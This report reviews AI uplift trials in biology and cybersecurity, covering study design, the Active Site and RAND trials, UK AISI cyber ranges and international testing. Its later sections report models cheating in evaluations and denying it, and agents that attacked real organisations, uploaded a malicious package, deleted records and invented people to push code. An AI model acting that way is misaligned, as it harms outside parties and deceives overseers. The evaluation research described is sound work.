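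Either approach depends on good reporting. *STREAM (ChemBio)* asks developers to state clearly which effects an uplift study does and does not have the power to detect. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* prefers rich description to formal tests, but it accepts that larger studies are better, other things being equal, because they are more likely to capture important ways people interact with AI.

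### Problems that a larger sample would not solve

Statistical power and confidence intervals account only for chance error. A trial with 10,000 people would have a narrow interval, but its estimate could still be wrong if the control group cheated, or irrelevant if the task was unlike anything an attacker would do.

Paskov and colleagues, including Shen Zhou Hong, the first author of the Active Site paper, examined such problems in an interview study. They approached 53 people and conducted 16 interviews in July and August 2025. The interviews covered 16 studies, which had from fewer than 20 to almost 5,000 participants, with a median of 110. Seven of these studies dealt in some way with worst-case misuse. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company, so the findings may miss problems specific to companies' internal trials.

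Paskov and colleagues sort nine challenges by three kinds of validity. They leave out the standard scheme's fourth kind, which covers statistical errors, because the problems interviewees raised were mainly about defining an effect, establishing its cause and generalising from it.

Two interviewees raised concerns about construct validity, the extent to which a study measures what it is supposed to measure. Researchers have to pick one route to the harm to keep a misuse study manageable, and one interviewee warned that finding no uplift on that route does not rule out uplift on the others. The other interviewee, who was running a cybersecurity study, worried that its simulated environments were not realistic enough, and asked "who cares about the uplift" in that case.

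Internal validity concerns whether access to AI caused the difference between the groups. Participants who know each other may share what they learn, and those in the control arm may secretly use AI. The model can also change during a study. One interviewee noticed that a model refused more requests after an update, and that the earlier version was no longer available. If everyone in the AI group gets the new version at once, the comparison remains fair but measures the effect of a changing product. If some people get it before others, the comparison may be distorted.

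External validity is the extent to which a finding applies to other people, places and times. Researchers can't recruit real attackers, and the students or professionals who stand in for them have different motives. People's skill with AI also changes. One interviewee, from an AI company, expected little uplift for people who had never used AI, but thought they might succeed after six months of learning. Another said that repeating a study with the same participants six months later would not give a clean comparison, because they would have become more familiar with AI.

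Reducing one of these problems often makes another worse. A long trial in a realistic setting gives participants more time to share information or cheat, and companies more time to change their models. A short, closely supervised trial avoids much of this but is less like real use. Paskov and colleagues therefore recommend basing policy on several studies with different designs. They warn that weak or poorly documented studies can create false confidence or lead to needlessly burdensome rules. One interviewee complained that companies' reports often omit whether participants had a day or a week, and whether they took a multiple-choice test or planned a whole project.

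Some proposed remedies need cooperation across the field, such as building a shared library of tasks and getting AI companies to guarantee that a model won't change during a study. Others need only a single research team. One interviewee recommended estimating the size of an effect instead of relying only on a test of whether AI helps. They also suggested that before a trial begins, researchers ask experts and decision-makers how well its task represents the real threat and what each possible result would imply, and then register the answers.

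## Competing explanations for small effects

AI models outscore virologists on written tests, yet they made little measurable difference to novices in the Active Site trial. Other studies show a similar contrast between computer and laboratory work. A literature review from mid-2026 lists 11 results from nine uplift trials in biology, two of which tested people at two levels of training. Nine of the results are for computer work, including the only two statistically significant gains. One was in the Scale and SecureBio study, and the other was in an Anthropic test in which PhD-level biologists scored 0.64 with a model and 0.37 with the internet alone, although even the best plans were not fully workable. Neither of the two laboratory studies, the Active Site trial and the ten-person Los Alamos pilot, found a significant gain.

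This pattern alone doesn't prove that AI helps more with tasks done on a computer, because effects of the same size can produce a significant result in one study and a null result in another. In the Scale and SecureBio study, novices with AI were about three and a half times as accurate as those without it, and the lower end of the confidence interval corresponds to roughly 2.4 times. The pooled estimate from the Active Site trial was a 1.4-fold gain, with an upper limit of 2.62. The ranges overlap slightly, but the two effects probably do differ in size.

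There are four main explanations for a small effect in an uplift trial: novices lacked hands-on skill, the models gave bad advice, participants used the models badly, or novices were the wrong people to test. If the obstacle was hands-on skill, better models will change little, but if it was bad advice, the models of 2026 may already be more dangerous than the trial suggests.

### Hands-on skill

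*Tacit Knowledge*, a Second Thoughts essay on AI and biological risk, argues that protocols for most of the relevant techniques have been public for decades, and that the hard part is carrying them out, which depends on intuitions biologists develop at the bench. On this view, a chatbot mainly helps people find instructions, which was already easy.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, supports this view with the history of state weapons programmes. *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* describes how a Soviet institute in Russia designed an anthrax weapon and sent extensive protocols and samples to a plant in Kazakhstan. The plant took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team of the designers came to work with them, and adapting the protocol to local equipment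 and conditions took a further three years of testing.

The Hear This Idea podcast interview *Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley on Barriers to Bioweapons* gives more examples, drawing on her oral history of the American and Soviet programmes. Leading virologists who joined a new Soviet centre in the 1970s needed about five years to learn weapons work, even with training from experienced weapons scientists. American veterans told her they needed about two decades. When she asked former weapons scientists whether a terrorist group could make a biological weapon, they first thought it would be easy, but changed their minds after going through the stages one by one.

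Some of the missing knowledge belongs to a single person, who may not realise they have it. Biologists can often see that cells are thriving, for example, but struggle to explain how they know. Other knowledge belongs to a team, and no member has all of it. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that AI can't supply either kind, because a novice can't judge whether a model's instructions are right, and someone still has to adapt even correct instructions to the local equipment and materials.

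This history is good evidence that written protocols were not enough for states trying to produce military weapons. It is weaker evidence about whether a novice can learn basic laboratory techniques, which is what Active Site tested. It also predates chatbots, which, unlike written protocols, can answer follow-up questions.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply to this kind of argument in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier* (SecureBio, October 2026). They object that people use the term "tacit knowledge" for everything from measuring liquids to an expert's judgement about a failed experiment, and they estimate how long a newcomer needs to learn each skill.

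| Skill | Time to learn |
|---|---|
| Manual techniques, such as measuring liquids and sterile work | Days with supervision, weeks without |
| Carrying out a protocol in order and on time | Weeks to months |
| Recognising common failures | Weeks to months |
| Adapting a protocol to other equipment or conditions | Months to years |
| Diagnosing failures that no document covers | Years |

They agree that expert judgement is a real barrier for novices, but think that basic skills are not. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedical science in 2022, and some 7,500 students, including high-schoolers, compete each year in iGEM, a contest to engineer living systems. Many people can clearly learn laboratory skills, but most of these students had teachers, equipment and classmates, so their success doesn't show that a person could learn the same skills alone from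 a chatbot.

The two sides disagree most about what an attacker would need. Jia and colleagues believe that the simplest route to misuse requires only basic skills. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley replies in effect that an attacker with a dangerous microbe must still process it, produce enough of it and find a way to spread it before it becomes a weapon, and that each stage needs different expertise. What an attacker needs depends largely on whether they want something like a military weapon or would settle for much less. The Active Site trial can't resolve the disagreement, because its tasks ended with a small amount of harmless virus.

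The trial provides evidence about individual skills. More than half of the internet group learned to grow cells within weeks, but far fewer assembled the DNA or produced the virus. To know whether participants lacked hands-on skill, researchers need to find out at which step they failed.

### Wrong advice

To assemble the DNA, participants first had to work out from the sequences of 17 pieces which ones would join to form each of two plasmids (small rings of DNA), and by which method. This step required no laboratory skill, and a model might be expected to solve this kind of problem.

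Hong and colleagues recorded that 60 of the 77 people in the AI group requested materials, and 56 requested the right ones. Only 12 of those 56, or about 21%, went on to make both plasmids, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle. In November 2026, Rodriguez and colleagues, from SecureBio and RAND, published a reanalysis based on chat transcripts and the participants' laboratory notebooks. They found that many of the 56 had requested several pieces of DNA, only some of them correct, and had then used the wrong ones. They therefore counted the pieces each person used in their last attempt.

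| AI group, DNA assembly | People |
|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested any materials | 60 |
| Included the right pieces in their request | 56 |
| Used the right pieces in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a suitable method | 29 |
| Made both plasmids | 12 |

Only 29 people therefore had a plan that could have worked. Twelve of them succeeded, so the success rate at the hands-on step may have been as high as 41%, about twice the rate based on the original records.

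Rodriguez and colleagues present 41% as an upper estimate because nobody knows how the other 31 people would have done with the right pieces and method. Those who solved the puzzle were probably more careful or more able than those who didn't, so they may also have been better at the bench. Counting only the last attempt could also raise the figure, because someone who used the right pieces, failed at the bench and then switched to the wrong pieces would count as having failed at the puzzle.

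If all 31 people without a workable plan would have failed anyway, the success rate would be 12 out of 60, or 20%. If they had done as well as the other 29, about 25 of the 60 would have succeeded. That would have raised the AI group's overall success rate at assembling DNA from 16% to about 32%, a large improvement. But 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan failed, so hands-on work was still a serious obstacle.

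The notebooks show what participants did, but not always why. A person can end up with the wrong pieces by following bad advice, misreading good advice or ignoring the model. The transcripts support the first explanation, since Rodriguez and colleagues found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice. Bad advice would also help explain why AI users did no better at this task than people who could only search the web. Hong and colleagues found that both groups requested correct materials at similar rates, but the reanalysis found that requests were a poor guide to what people used.

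According to Rodriguez and colleagues, models from 2026 no longer make several of the mistakes that mattered in the trial. The older models were also much less reliable when a participant's question was poorly written. They conclude that future trials could find more uplift. Some caution is reasonable, because SecureBio had argued against the tacit-knowledge barrier nine days earlier in a piece that shares an author with the reanalysis. But the notebook counts depend less on judgment than a reading of the transcripts does, and better advice on choosing DNA would remove only one of the obstacles.

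A model may also underperform without telling its user, but nobody has shown that this happened in the Active Site trial.

### Poor use of the models

Participants had only a four-hour general course on chatbots, and 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. Their use of the models ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments that models process.

Luca Righetti points out in the post for METR that a trial like this measures a model's ability and its users' skill together. People may be slow to learn how to get the most from AI, and other developers may take months to build tools that make a new model more useful. The trial could therefore understate what the same models would let people do a year later.

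If poor use were the main problem, one might expect people who used AI more to succeed more often. Hong and colleagues checked this only for growing cells, because too few people succeeded at the later tasks. The odds ratio for success was 1.39 (confidence interval 0.71 to 2.73) for heavier use and 0.95 (0.59 to 1.52) for uploading more images. Neither differed significantly from 1, the value that means no relationship. People with more prior experience of AI didn't clearly gain more from it either (p = 0.12).

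These checks count only slightly against the explanation. The interval extends to 2.73, so heavier use could still help substantially. Participants also chose how much to use the models, and those whose cells kept dying had more reason to ask for help, which could hide a real benefit. Heavy users may also use AI poorly, for example by sending many vague questions. The best test would randomly assign some AI users to weeks of coaching, including practice with photographs from the laboratory, and compare them with AI users who had only the short course.

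Poor use of AI could also help explain why the benchmark results were more alarming than the trial's. Hong and colleagues note that experts write the questions in many benchmarks, using technical terms that a novice may not know. They think benchmarks may overstate how useful AI is to untrained novices, and that the trial may understate what more skilled users could achieve. They suggest that software could help by prompting the user for missing details or by showing instructions over a view of the workbench.

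How much a user's skill matters also depends on the model. If newer models cope better with badly written questions, as Rodriguez and colleagues found, novices may get more from them without learning to write better questions. A later trial could therefore show some of the uplift lost to poor use in 2025, even if its participants were no better at using AI.

### Novices or trained people

The main argument for testing novices is that there are so many of them. Suppose that one person in a million would try to cause mass deaths. That would be 300 people among 300 million Americans, but an expected 0.2 among 200,000 with a PhD in biology. For the two groups to be equally dangerous, the biologists would have to be 1,500 times as likely to succeed. This is possible if novices hardly ever succeed. If a novice had a one in 100,000 chance of completing every stage of an attack, the biologists would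 need a success rate of only 1.5%. But if a novice's chance were 1%, the biologists would be less dangerous as a group even if they always succeeded.

Hong and colleagues suggest that differences in expertise may explain why their results look less impressive than recent demonstrations in which AI systems worked with trained researchers. Many people have training that falls between that of a complete novice and a PhD. At the 2022 rate, American universities graduate more than a million people in biology or biomedical science every decade. Some of them may lack only one skill or piece of knowledge that a model could supply.

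If trained people benefit from new models before novices do, companies that base release decisions only on novices' results could release several models that already help trained people.

In the METR post, Righetti agrees that trials with experts are essential, but he thinks the novice trial is informative about other threats because models' scores on many benchmarks rise together across different fields. That is good evidence that a model which improves at one subject will improve at others, but weaker evidence that different people will benefit equally, since a trained biologist may recognise a wrong answer that would mislead a novice for a week.

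Ben Ouagrham-Gormley would not expect the work to be easy even for trained people. The Soviet virologists who spent five years learning weapons work were already experts, and she says skill with one microbe transfers poorly to another. But she accepts that AI may help experts find and fix problems in their experiments. She also wants bodies such as the US National Academies of Sciences to study what scientists can and can't do with AI in real experiments.

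Trials with experts are harder to run than trials with novices, partly because experts are harder to recruit. Experts also differ more from one another than novices do. One might be a researcher with three years of experience growing cells, and another a professor with 20 years in virology. These differences could easily be larger than the effect of AI, so a trial that simply divided experts into two groups would need many people.

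A crossover trial reduces this problem. Each expert does one task with AI and a similar task without it, in random order, so the researchers can compare each person with themselves. If ρ is the correlation between a person's scores on the two tasks, the number of people needed, as a share of those needed for a trial with two separate groups, is

(1 − ρ) / 2

If each person's scores on the two tasks have a correlation of 0.8, a crossover trial needs only a tenth as many people as a trial with separate groups, for example 20 instead of 200. But the two tasks must be equally difficult, and what people learn from the model during the first task may help them with the second. Active Site's eight-week sequence would also be hard to run twice with each person.

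Trials with teams need even more people, because the members of a team share their knowledge and produce one result. A trial with 20 teams of five would need 100 experts and produce only 20 results. The tasks would also have to be new, because many trained biologists could already grow cells and assemble DNA without AI. Researchers would have to measure the time saved or choose harder work, which may be closer to the dangerous research they want to avoid.

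### What a repeat with 2026 models would show

Active Site says it is committed to repeating and refining its trial. If it used the same tasks with new novices and 2026 models, the four explanations would predict different results.

| Explanation | Likely result of a repeat |
|---|---|
| Hands-on skill | More AI users choose the right DNA, but most still fail at the bench |
| Wrong advice | AI users clearly outperform the internet group at assembling DNA |
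| Poor use | Little change with the same short training, but a clear gain for people with weeks of coaching |
| Wrong participants | Little difference among novices, but a gain in a separate trial with trained people |

Parry and colleagues collected forecasts for a 2026 repeat. The median forecast was that 7% of novices with AI would complete all three core tasks, compared with 5.2% in 2025. This best fits the explanation that hands-on skill is the main barrier. But the forecasters answered before Rodriguez and colleagues showed how many AI users had worked with the wrong DNA.

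A repeat trial of the same size could easily miss the improvement that the wrong-advice explanation predicts. Suppose 2026 models raised the AI group's success at assembling DNA to 32%, the most optimistic figure from the reanalysis, while the internet group stayed at 18%. With about 77 people in each group, the trial would have little better than an even chance of finding a significant difference. It would need about 155 people in each group for an 80% chance on a two-sided test.

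A larger repeat could still leave the cause unclear. If AI users did better, it might be because the new models gave more accurate answers or interpreted vague questions better. If they did no better, the obstacle might be a lack of hands-on skill, or they might still not know how to use the models well.

Giving another group complete and correct written instructions for the harmless tasks would help distinguish between these explanations. If most of that group still failed, the main obstacle would be hands-on skill, and more accurate instructions from a model would make little difference. If they did far better than the AI group, the more likely obstacle would be the models' advice or how people used it. However, this comparison would not show the most that AI could contribute, because a model can also help when an experiment goes wrong. The researchers would therefore need to record whether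 each person finished, where they failed, and which materials they used.

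## Testing cyber claims with people and then with agents

Repeating the Active Site trial would take months of laboratory work. Cyber challenges are quicker to reuse because they exist entirely on computers. In 2026 RAND reused the challenges from its own trial, which had found little evidence that AI helped people carry out attacks. Four weeks after publishing that result, RAND reported that newer models could solve every challenge almost by themselves.

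### A trial with chatbots

UK AISI commissioned the trial to find out how much AI helps attackers who are not experts. Between September 2025 and January 2026, 157 people worked on challenges in network operations, operating systems, and finding and exploiting software flaws. The challenges included three attack chains, each a series of questions leading from the start of an attack to its goal. Aguirre and colleagues gave about half the participants access to AI models, including OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which participants used as chatbots with the safeguards on.

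Nearly everyone failed the harder chains, with or without AI, so only the easiest could show much of a difference. There, AI raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and 5 among participants with a technical background. Uplift in completing whole chains was generally not statistically significant.

A gain of 18 points can be a null result here because splitting 157 people by skill level leaves small groups. If, for example, 19 of 40 novices finished with AI and 12 of 40 finished without it, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, about 11% of the time. The 95% confidence interval would run from roughly 4 points worse to 39 points better. With 80 people in each group and the same success rates, chance would produce such a gap about 2% of the time.

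Aguirre and colleagues suggest that the larger gain for novices may reflect "skill-levelling", a pattern in other studies where AI helps the weakest performers most. The evidence for this is even weaker, because it depends on comparing two uncertain gains. With 40 people in each of the four groups, a 13-point gap between the gains would arise by chance about 40% of the time. Technical participants may also have had less room to improve on an easy chain.

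AI helped novices most on the first questions. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, meaning that it gave them some mixture of basic skill and motivation to continue. A trial that counts only completed attacks would miss most of this effect. The effect could still matter outside a trial, because a novice who gets past the first obstacle may keep trying for weeks. The researchers therefore advise companies to prepare for more persistent attackers.

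Among participants who completed a challenge, novices with AI finished 2.2 times faster than those without it, and technical participants with AI finished 1.4 times faster. Neither result was statistically significant. Both also exclude everyone who failed, so the groups compared are no longer the ones randomly assigned. If AI helped some slower novices finish who would otherwise have failed, their long times would make the speed gain look smaller than it was.

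Half of the participants with AI had a model refuse a request, and 40% of those people, about a fifth of all the AI users, needed three or more follow-ups. Active Site had removed the safety filters from its models, so the two trials measured different things. RAND's result applies to the chatbots available to the public in 2025, and it probably understates what the same people could have done with an unrestricted model.

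### The same challenges with an agent

The re-test in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) used Claude Code, an Anthropic agent that writes and runs programs. With Anthropic's Sonnet and Opus 4.6 models, it solved each challenge in under an hour, and all of them for less than $20 in total. The researchers' prompts contained no meaningful cyber knowledge, and they intervened only slightly, to get around processes that had hung. People in the trial had eight hours, and almost none finished the harder challenges.

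Anthropic released Opus 4.6 in February 2026, soon after the trial ended and more than three months before RAND published the results in May. The results were therefore already out of date as a description of what the public could do with AI when they were published.

The re-test showed that publicly available AI can put attacks of this kind within reach of non-experts, contrary to the reassuring conclusion a reader might have drawn from the trial. It did not contradict the trial's finding about people using 2025 chatbots.

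RAND changed both the models and the way they worked, so the re-test can't show how much each change contributed. The security company Forescout also changed both when it repeated its test of whether people with limited experience could use AI to find and exploit flaws. According to Black Hat MEA's *Have AI agents moved from assistants to autonomous hackers?*, Forescout this time gave the models a command line and analysis tools instead of a chat window. Some public models could then find and exploit flaws by themselves, although false positives remained common. Testing a 2025 model as an agent and a 2026 model as a chatbot would separate the two causes.

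The re-test also had no human control arm. This matters less than usual because the original trial had already tested people without AI on the same challenges. Chance can't plausibly explain a change from almost no successes to success on every challenge.

The claim about novices is less well supported, because no novices took part and RAND inferred it from the simplicity of the prompts. The researchers knew that each challenge had a solution, and they could recognise when a process had hung. A beginner might give up or fail to notice that the agent was stuck. Sperisen and colleagues accept that some people would find even installing Claude Code daunting, though they expect this obstacle to shrink, partly because chatbots can help.

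A small trial could test the inference. If 5% of novices completed a harder chain without AI and 50% did so with an agent, a trial with about 20 people per group would have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The Active Site trial would have needed hundreds of people per group to detect a doubling.

In at least one case, a model exploited progress that a different model had made on the same target. Sperisen and colleagues treat this as a warning about systems that have been only partly repaired after an attack. It also means not every run started from a clean target, so some reported times and costs may be too low.

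None of the targets had defenders. Sperisen and colleagues think it reasonable to assume that unskilled novices can exploit many unpatched systems "very soon, if not now". That is plausible for a neglected server with a known flaw, but it is a much weaker guide to attacks on a company whose staff watch for intruders and respond. The researchers recommend adding active defenders to future tests. This would make the tests more realistic, but also more expensive and harder to compare, because the same model might succeed against one team and fail against another.

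### How quickly a result expires

UK AISI uses a measure called the time horizon to track how fast models are improving at cyber tasks. A model's time horizon is how long a human expert would need for the tasks that the model completes with a given reliability. For example, UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* estimates that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

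In November 2025, the institute estimated that the time horizon was doubling every eight months, the same figure that the UK AI Security Institute gave in its trends report that December. By February 2026, its estimate was 4.7 months. If the doubling time is d months, the horizon grows over t months by a factor of

2^(t / d)

The newest models in the RAND trial dated from August 2025, nine months before publication. If trials ran every six months with the same delay, the newest models with published results would be between nine and 15 months old at any given time.

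| Age of the tested models | Growth at an 8-month doubling time | Growth at a 4.7-month doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.7 times | 2.4 times |
| 9 months | 2.2 times | 3.8 times |
| 15 months | 3.7 times | 9.1 times |

Even the faster rate may be an underestimate, because Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, both from April 2026, substantially exceeded the trend. UK AISI could not tell whether they marked a lasting acceleration. The institute was also running out of tasks hard enough to test new models. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks on every attempt, and the institute had the fewest human completion times for those tasks.

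A model's success rate on a whole attack can change much more abruptly than its time horizon. Suppose an attack has 32 steps, the model has the same chance of success at each, and one failure ends the attempt. With a 90% chance per step, the model completes the attack 3% of the time (0.9³²). At 95% it succeeds 19% of the time, and at 99% it succeeds 72% of the time. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can retry a failed step, but they show that a modest improvement could take a model from almost never completing an attack to usually completing it.

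According to TechInformed, the International AI Safety Report 2026 found that AI systems could not reliably carry out long, multi-stage attacks without people. It described agents that lost track of what they had done and could not recover from simple errors. These findings began to look dated in April, when a model completed a 32-step attack in one of UK AISI's tests.

Expiry is less of a problem under Luca Righetti's proposal in the METR post. He suggests running a trial about every six months, only to check whether the quick tests that companies run on each model still predict what people can do with it. For example, if several trials found no uplift from models below a certain benchmark score, a company could release a new model below that score without waiting for a trial of that model. But the most capable new model will often score higher than any model in a past trial, so the company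 would have to extrapolate.

Six-monthly trials are more practical for cyber than for biology, where a single laboratory trial cost $1.9 million. Publishing faster would help at least as much as running trials more often. If RAND had published three months after the models it tested came out, instead of nine, a six-monthly cycle would have meant that the latest result covered models that were three to nine months old.

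Righetti limits the proposal to releases that a company can reverse to a meaningful degree, which rules out open-weight models. He says the approach also fails if the possible harm between trials is intolerable or the wait for the next trial is too long.

The time between trials matters because open-weight models now follow the leading ones closely. UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from June 2026, performed about as well on short cyber tasks as Opus 4.6 had four months earlier. Opus 4.6 was one of the two models in RAND's re-test, which came out the same month. GLM-5.2 was up to seven months behind on longer simulated attacks, so it might not have solved every RAND challenge. But six months between trials is about as long as it takes for a similar capability to appear in an open-weight model, which nobody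 can withdraw.

### What a cyber range measures

UK AISI built a cyber range, "The Last Ones", that simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 computers in four sections. The attack has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network, so the range does not test the initial break-in. The agent works alone until it succeeds or uses up a fixed number of tokens, usually 100 million. A 100-million-token run with Opus 4.6 cost about $85.

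UK AISI counts how many steps the agent completes and whether it reaches the end.

| Model | Token limit | Average steps completed | Complete attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 10 million | 1.7 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 10 million | 9.8 | None |
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 100 million | 16 | None |
| Mythos Preview (April 2026) | 100 million | 22 | 3 of 10 |

The first two rows come from *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, and the last two from UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. At the same token limit, newer models completed almost six times as many steps as older ones. Raising the limit, which required no technical skill, took the same model from about 10 steps to 16. A test with a small budget can therefore make a model look much safer than it would be in the hands of someone willing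 to spend more.

Counting steps makes partial attacks look more complete than they are. In the earlier paper, the best run completed 22 of the 32 steps (69%), but an expert would need only about 6 of the estimated 14 hours for the whole attack (43%) to do the same. UK AISI has since raised its estimate for the whole attack from 14 hours to 20, so the human times are only approximate.

A later version of Mythos Preview completed the attack in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 for the first version and 3 for GPT-5.5. With so few attempts, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the two Mythos versions about 37% of the time. But the later version also solved a second range in 3 of 10 attempts. This range, "Cooling Tower", is a simulated attack on industrial controls that no model had completed before. The first version got stuck in the office part of that network, so its failure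 was weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment. Test results can evidently go out of date even when a model's name stays the same.

For an attacker, a success rate of 3 in 10 may be enough. Five independent attempts at that rate would produce at least one success 83% of the time. On a real network, though, a failed attempt may alert the defenders and make the next one harder. "The Last Ones" has no defenders or defensive software, and it does not penalise an agent for setting off alarms. It also contains a route that the designers planted. UK AISI concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once it had access.

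Agents can also inflate their scores by cheating, for example by searching online for a solution or attacking the computer that runs the test. UK AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model tested sometimes tried to cheat, and that models often did not admit it when asked. The institute's staff therefore read transcripts by hand before publishing capability results.

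UK AISI and CAISI's *Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that four publicly released closed-weight models had completed "The Last Ones" by August 2026, the best in 7 of 10 attempts. The Decoder reported that GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Mythos 5 came close to completing it on average. The range could no longer distinguish well between the strongest models.

UK AISI built harder ranges in consultation with the National Cyber Security Centre, Britain's cyber defence agency. UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on December 1, gives results for the hardest range, which has stronger security controls and no planted route. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, while its GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in every completed run. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its completed runs, and the fastest took 5 hours 18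 minutes and cost about $50, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). A model with a true success rate of 74% would succeed 12 times in a row only about 3% of the time.

The models found routes that nobody had prepared for them, which removes one of the main objections to the earlier range. Other objections remain, because UK AISI had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, no security team was watching, and Thesis9 notes that a set-up error gave GPT-6.2 Astra a head start. The National Cyber Security Centre nevertheless responded to the result by urging organisations to revisit their risk assessments, according to Zorz (2026) in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range*.

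The new range separated GPT-5.6 Sol from GPT-6 Astra but can't separate GPT-6 Astra from a more capable model. A large set of graded challenges measures the same improvement more fully. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, which the security company Irregular produced with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges built on real systems, while GPT-5.6 Sol solved 34. More than half the challenges remain unsolved, so this test can still measure improvement in later models.

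UK AISI says it expects to test other companies' models in future. It may not get access to all of them before release. eWeek's *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* reports that Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1.

### Attacks outside the tests

Some tests in 2026 accidentally produced evidence about real networks. In September, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models had entered other organisations' systems during capture-the-flag exercises. According to their prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left them connected.

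In the most serious case, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public repository from which most Python users install software. Fifteen systems installed it, and one leaked login details that the model used to enter a security company's database. In another case, Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target, downloading user data and deleting records.

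These incidents show that models can get past the defences of at least some real organisations. They do not provide a success rate. The incidents involved seven runs, and Anthropic initially reviewed 141,006, but very few of those 141,006 would have included any attempt on an outside target. Nobody had asked the models to attack these organisations, so the incidents are mainly evidence about how models behave when a task goes wrong. They can't show how much AI would have helped someone who wanted to attack the same organisations.

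The models also ran without the safeguards that public versions have. Anthropic found that the cyber filters on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth. The incidents are therefore stronger evidence of what an unrestricted model can do than of what a customer could get a public model to do.

UK AISI had its own incident in July, when agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs on its cyber ranges, according to its *Incident Report*. The institute had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools. In the worst case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press for the code's approval. A human maintainer became suspicious and refused. Current ranges have no one like that maintainer, which is a good reason to expect some attacks that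 succeed on a range to fail elsewhere. But UK AISI warned that in several cases only human vigilance had stopped the agents from succeeding.

The institute paused its highest-risk cyber tests after the incident. UK AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) announced on October 1 that most testing could resume, with live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access. These controls make the tests safer but may deny an agent tools that a real attacker would have.

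Deliberate attacks are closer to the misuse that governments worry about. Booz Allen's *The Offensive Frontier* (2026) cites an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in late 2025, in which AI did almost all the work. It also cites reports that suspected Chinese state hackers used autonomous tools against several government organisations in an Asian country in August 2026. Booz Allen is a consultancy with an interest in selling cyber defence, but the cases do show that real attackers use AI. What those attackers would have achieved without it is unknown. Skilled, well-funded groups broke into government networks long before they had language models, so AI may have saved them labour without giving them access they could not have gained otherwise.

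Counting recorded software flaws avoids relying on a few striking cases, but a rise in the count would not show that attacks had become more common or more harmful. Attackers might use one flaw against a single company and another against thousands, and they might switch to new flaws without attacking more often. They may also exploit some flaws without anyone noticing.

Such counts also do not separate attacks that used AI from attacks that did not. The number of recorded flaws could rise whether AI was mainly helping attackers or mainly helping defenders, who can repair a flaw if they find it first. In a two-week exercise, for example, UK AISI staff used AI models to find and fix several real problems in a test copy of their own research platform.

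Measuring how much AI adds to attacks would require comparing similar attackers with and without it. RAND recommends a shared database linking AI misuse to malicious activity, which would be a start. AI companies could report how people misuse the models they host, and investigators could check whether the same people later attacked anyone. The records would still miss attackers who run open-weight models on their own computers, and investigators could easily mistake them for people working without AI.

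## Testing shared between allied governments

Governments can link AI misuse to real attacks more easily than outside researchers can, because their police and intelligence agencies see evidence that never becomes public. They can use some of that evidence to design tests. A US executive order of June 2026 sets up a classified process for measuring models' cyber capabilities. Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) says the director of the National Security Agency then decides which models count as "covered frontier models".

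Companies also give governments access to models that they may withhold from everyone else, including unreleased models and versions with some safety filters disabled. UK AISI uses versions with disabled filters in its cyber tests.

A second government testing the same model may know of threats that the first had not considered, and it can check the first government's method. This check is most useful when the two teams work separately, because teams that share software and test questions can make the same mistakes, and then their agreement is weak evidence.

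### The Network's three exercises

The Network dates from November 2024. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member. In December 2025 the Network replaced "safety" in its name with "measurement, evaluation and science", which describes its joint work more accurately. CAISI's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists promoting innovation and countering "authoritarian influence" among the reasons for American participation.

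Members have published three joint exercises.

| Exercise | Led by | What they tested | Main problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | US, UK, Singapore | One model on school mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages | The institutes' settings differed, and so did their scores |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, UK | Two models on harmful requests in ten languages, and one of them on cyber tasks | Automated graders accepted some harmful answers |
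| July 2025 | Singapore, UK | Two models as agents on fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and two on cyber tasks | Automated graders often disagreed with people, and some test computers had faults |

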